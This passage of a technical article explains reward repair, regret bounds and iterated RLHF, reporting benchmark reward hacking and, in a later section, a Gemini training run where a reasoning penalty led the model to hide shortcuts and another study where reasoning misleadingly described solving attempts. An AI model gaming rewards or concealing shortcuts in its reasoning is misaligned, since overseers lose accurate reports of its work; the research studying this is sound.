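2. It runs this policy k times, and a reference policy k times. The reference might be an older policy or one that imitates a few demonstrations.
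3. A person compares every run of the first policy with every run of the second, which makes k² comparisons, and says which run of each pair is better.
4. The system fits g to all comparisons so far and adds it to the original proxy.

In coactive learning, the user produces the better object. Here the reference policy supplies the alternative and the person only judges, so a comparison works like a correction only when the person prefers that alternative.

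To fit g, the system minimizes a loss with three parts. Write g(τ) for the total correction along a run τ, with later steps discounted:

```
loss  =  preference loss of (proxy + g) on all pairs
         + λ₁ · average of [ g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² ]   over pairs the proxy ranks correctly
         + λ₂ · average of g(preferred run)²      over pairs the proxy ranks wrongly
```

The first part is small if the repaired reward gives higher totals to the runs that the person preferred. The second discourages changes where the proxy already ranked the runs correctly. When the proxy ranked a pair in the wrong order, the system could raise the reward of the preferred run or lower that of the other, and the third part penalizes raising it. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the comparisons eventually outweigh the second and third parts.

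A small example, similar to one in the paper, shows why lowering is usually better. Suppose there are four options and the reference policy always chooses B:

| Option | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B (reference) | 4 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 2 |

The system chooses A, and the person prefers B. If the system lowers A below 4, C has the highest reward, and C is in fact the best option. If it raises B above 10 instead, it will choose B in the next round, compare B with itself and learn nothing more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in cases like this one with n options, comparing random pairs takes n/2 comparisons on average to make the same progress as their method makes with one.

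The loop can also stop too early. Suppose C is worth only 4 and D is worth 5. After the first repair, the system chooses C, which beats B, as the proxy predicted. The system gets no feedback that would lower C's proxy reward, so it never tries D and earns 1 less than it could in every later round. In coactive learning terms, the feedback stops being α-informative once the system's policy beats the reference, and the slack then grows with every round.

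### Four benchmarks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments known for reward hacking, which means earning a high proxy reward in ways the designer didn't want.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | What the policy does | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
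| Insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Blocks the on-ramp so that highway traffic stays fast | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomato garden | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | Waters some of the tomatoes | 361 |

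The pandemic proxy omits a cost, but g can add it because g is a neural network that takes the whole transition as input, including changes in restrictions. It could not add a cost that depended on something outside the simulator.

A program that knew the true reward answered the comparisons, making more errors when two runs were close in reward. The researchers explain that so many expert judgements would have cost too much. At one minute per comparison, a person would need 104 hours for a single round of the pandemic task, although its 6,241 pairs come from only 158 runs.

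The repaired rewards led to policies that beat the reference policy in all four environments. After two rounds, reward repair scored well above every alternative except in the traffic environment, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. By then, reward repair had used 722 comparisons in each of the traffic and tomato environments, 3,042 in the insulin environment and 12,482 in the pandemic environment. By the end of the experiments, it matched or beat every alternative in every environment. In a larger set of nine runs per method, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round in every environment except traffic.

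In the tomato garden, the alternatives failed in different ways. After 1,800 comparisons, the system trained from scratch had learned that people prefer runs that visit more tomatoes. But it rewarded every moment spent next to a tomato, so its policy stayed beside one. Its reward treated a means as an end, like the learned rewards that Marklund and colleagues describe. Another system corrected the proxy but compared only its own runs with one another. Those runs all went to the sprinkler and differed only in how many tomatoes they visited on the way, so the comparisons raised the reward along that route and the policy never explored the rest of the garden.

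The results depended on the loss as well as on the choice of runs. With only the first part of the loss, reward repair was less stable and scored lower in all four environments. In the tomato garden, it overvalued whatever the reference policy did.

The quality of the reference policy mattered surprisingly little, and even an untrained, random one left the results largely unchanged. The four-option example suggests that a poor reference could end the repair early, but the hacking policies in these benchmarks were apparently bad enough for a random policy to provide a useful contrast.

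### Where the repair failed

The repaired insulin reward held up only for as much training as the system had used during the repair. When the researchers trained a new policy on it for much longer, the patient's health eventually worsened again. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training did no harm. In the regret proofs, the user corrects whatever the optimizer finds, but here the comparisons ended before the longer training began, so nobody judged the behaviour it produced.

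Noise was another limit. In the tomato garden, a slight increase in random errors made no difference, but performance dropped when the researchers doubled the noise parameter. At that level, the program's accuracy falls to 75 percent on pairs that it used to judge correctly 90 percent of the time.

Repair also needs a proxy that contains some information. When the researchers replaced the tomato proxy with a random neural network, the method did not reach near-optimal performance. They recommend learning from scratch in such cases.

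### What the regret theorem covers

The paper's regret bound applies to a variant of the method with additional exploration. The setting is tabular, with finitely many states and actions, and it requires that:

- the total reward of a run is w*·φ(τ), where the system knows the d features in φ
- the person prefers one run to another with a probability that depends on the difference in total reward, according to a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model
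- the system knows limits W and B on the lengths of w* and φ(τ).

The variant keeps track of all policies that could still be the best one. It compares the optimized policy with the reference only if both belong to this set and the system is sufficiently uncertain about the difference between them. "Sufficiently" means within a factor C₁ ≥ 1 of the most uncertain pair in the set. Otherwise it compares that most uncertain pair. If the system knows how actions lead from one state to another, then with high probability

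```
cumulative regret  ≤  Õ( C₁ · (κ√λ·W + κ√d + BW√d) · √(Td) )
```

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithms, and λ is a setting of the algorithm that must be at least B/κ. Regret in each round is the average shortfall of the two policies compared. If the system has to learn how the world works, the bound still grows like √T, with further factors for the numbers of states, actions and steps.

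The number κ measures how little a comparison can reveal. If one run is far better than another, the person will almost certainly choose it whether the difference is 5 or 6, so the choice reveals little about the size of the difference. For BW = 6, κ is about 405.

An earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues has the same bound, up to constants, without starting from a proxy. The bound also doesn't depend on the proxy's quality. The theorem therefore shows that starting from a bad proxy raises the bound by at most a constant factor, but it doesn't explain why starting from a useful one saved so many comparisons in the benchmarks.

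The theorem doesn't cover the benchmark experiments. Finding all policies that could still be best is intractable for neural networks, so the experiments set C₁ to zero, which turns off the additional exploration. The true rewards also weren't linear in features known beforehand, and training didn't necessarily find the best policy for the current reward.

A second theorem covers the version without exploration. If the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference. This is because the policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so none of its runs rank below a run of the reference, and the repaired reward agrees with the person about all these pairs. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy ever stops changing or limit the loss before then. It also assumes that the person judges without error, by how far each run's actions fall short of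 the best ones, whereas the program in the experiments compared total rewards and made errors.

### A direct measurement of regret

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured cumulative regret in three random environments that satisfy the first theorem's assumptions. Each had six states, three actions and runs of four steps, so the system could find the best policy by checking all 729. They chose proxies whose best policies were among the worst quarter by true reward. Over 50,000 rounds with the exploration turned on, cumulative regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half of every experiment.

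However, the researchers had to let the system rule out policies on far less evidence than the theorem requires. With the theorem's values, it would never have ruled out any policy. They chose a setting that kept the best policy among the remaining candidates in at least 99 percent of test rounds. The experiment therefore supports the theorem's rate of growth but not its constants.

*Derivation:* These constants make the bound very large. With B = 4, W = 1.5 and d = 18 (one feature for each pair of state and action), the expression inside Õ is about 1.7 million for C₁ = 1 and T = 50,000. The most any system could lose here is 12 per round, or 600,000 in total. Even without the hidden constants and logarithms, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about round 400,000.

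### Repeated correction of language models

Developers of language models use a similar loop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score highly on the reward model. Optimizing a fixed reward model for too long often makes the responses worse by people's own standards, much as in the tests by Huang and colleagues. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the term overoptimization for this. Iterated RLHF is meant to prevent it by collecting comparisons of the latest model's responses, retraining the reward model and optimizing again.

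Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four iterations of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and defined the true reward. In each iteration, it compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The reward models trained on these comparisons had only 70 or 160 million parameters, to imitate cases where human preferences are too complex for the learned reward to capture fully. The researchers repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

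In the first iteration, the true reward collapsed to negative values once training had moved the language model far from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive at the same distance if each iteration had restarted from the original model. The gap between learned and true reward narrowed from one iteration to the next, but most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth, whichever settings the researchers used. Average scores also didn't show the full problem, because the distributions of the two rewards drifted apart again late in every iteration.

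Two choices made the most difference:

- **Old comparisons.** Training the reward model on all comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. The cost of training the reward model then grows with each iteration.
- **The starting point.** Returning to the original language model before each optimization was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest model instead, it overoptimized again in the second iteration and never recovered. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a mixture of earlier versions gave steady improvement but couldn't rescue the runs that had gone most wrong.

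Combining old reward models, for example by averaging their scores, worked less well than keeping the data when the reward models were small. With the larger ones, it worked almost as well by the fourth iteration.

Both choices bring the procedure closer to the setting of the regret theorems. The preference perceptron also keeps every past correction in its weights and searches for each proposal from scratch. A language model that is trained further from its previous version retains the effects of the old reward, and a better reward may not undo them.

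### A penalty that reached only what was visible

A correction sometimes changes how a failure looks without fixing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

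During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. But features typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

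It follows that, if the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46.

In the linear model, mentioning a shortcut is a visible attribute, and taking one is an attribute that the penalty on the reasoning doesn't measure. At the start the two usually occurred together, so penalizing mentions might have seemed as good as penalizing the shortcuts themselves, but training weakened that connection. A coactive user would have had to return a solution she preferred, whereas this penalty rewarded taking the shortcut without mentioning it, which is no improvement over taking it openly.

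A different kind of penalty had a similar effect in experiments with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models penalized during training for moving away from their original behaviour still learned to take shortcuts, but their written reasoning misleadingly described an attempt to solve the problem.

### Which assumptions the experiments met

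The Gemini run was an accident, and its figures describe how often the model took and mentioned shortcuts, not how much utility anyone lost. In the other experiments, the true objective stayed fixed and a program gave the feedback. They differ in the remaining assumptions:

| | Reward repair, benchmarks | Reward repair, tiny environments | Iterated RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the learned reward match the true one? | Not guaranteed | Yes | Probably not exactly |
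| Does the system find the best option under its reward? | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Does the feedback include a better option whenever one exists? | No, the reference may be worse | No, but additional exploration makes up for this | No, the model writes both responses |
| Did the researchers measure cumulative regret? | No | Yes | No |

The benchmark and language-model studies report policy quality after each round or at each stage of training. Methods that end with similarly good policies can differ widely in total regret. Suppose the best policy scores 1, and two methods both start at −1 and reach 0.9 by round ten. If the first reaches 0.9 in round two and stays there, its total regret is 2.9. If the second stays at −1 through round nine, its total regret is 18.1. In a simulator, the slower method only takes more computing time, but the difference would matter if each round's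 policy treated a real patient.
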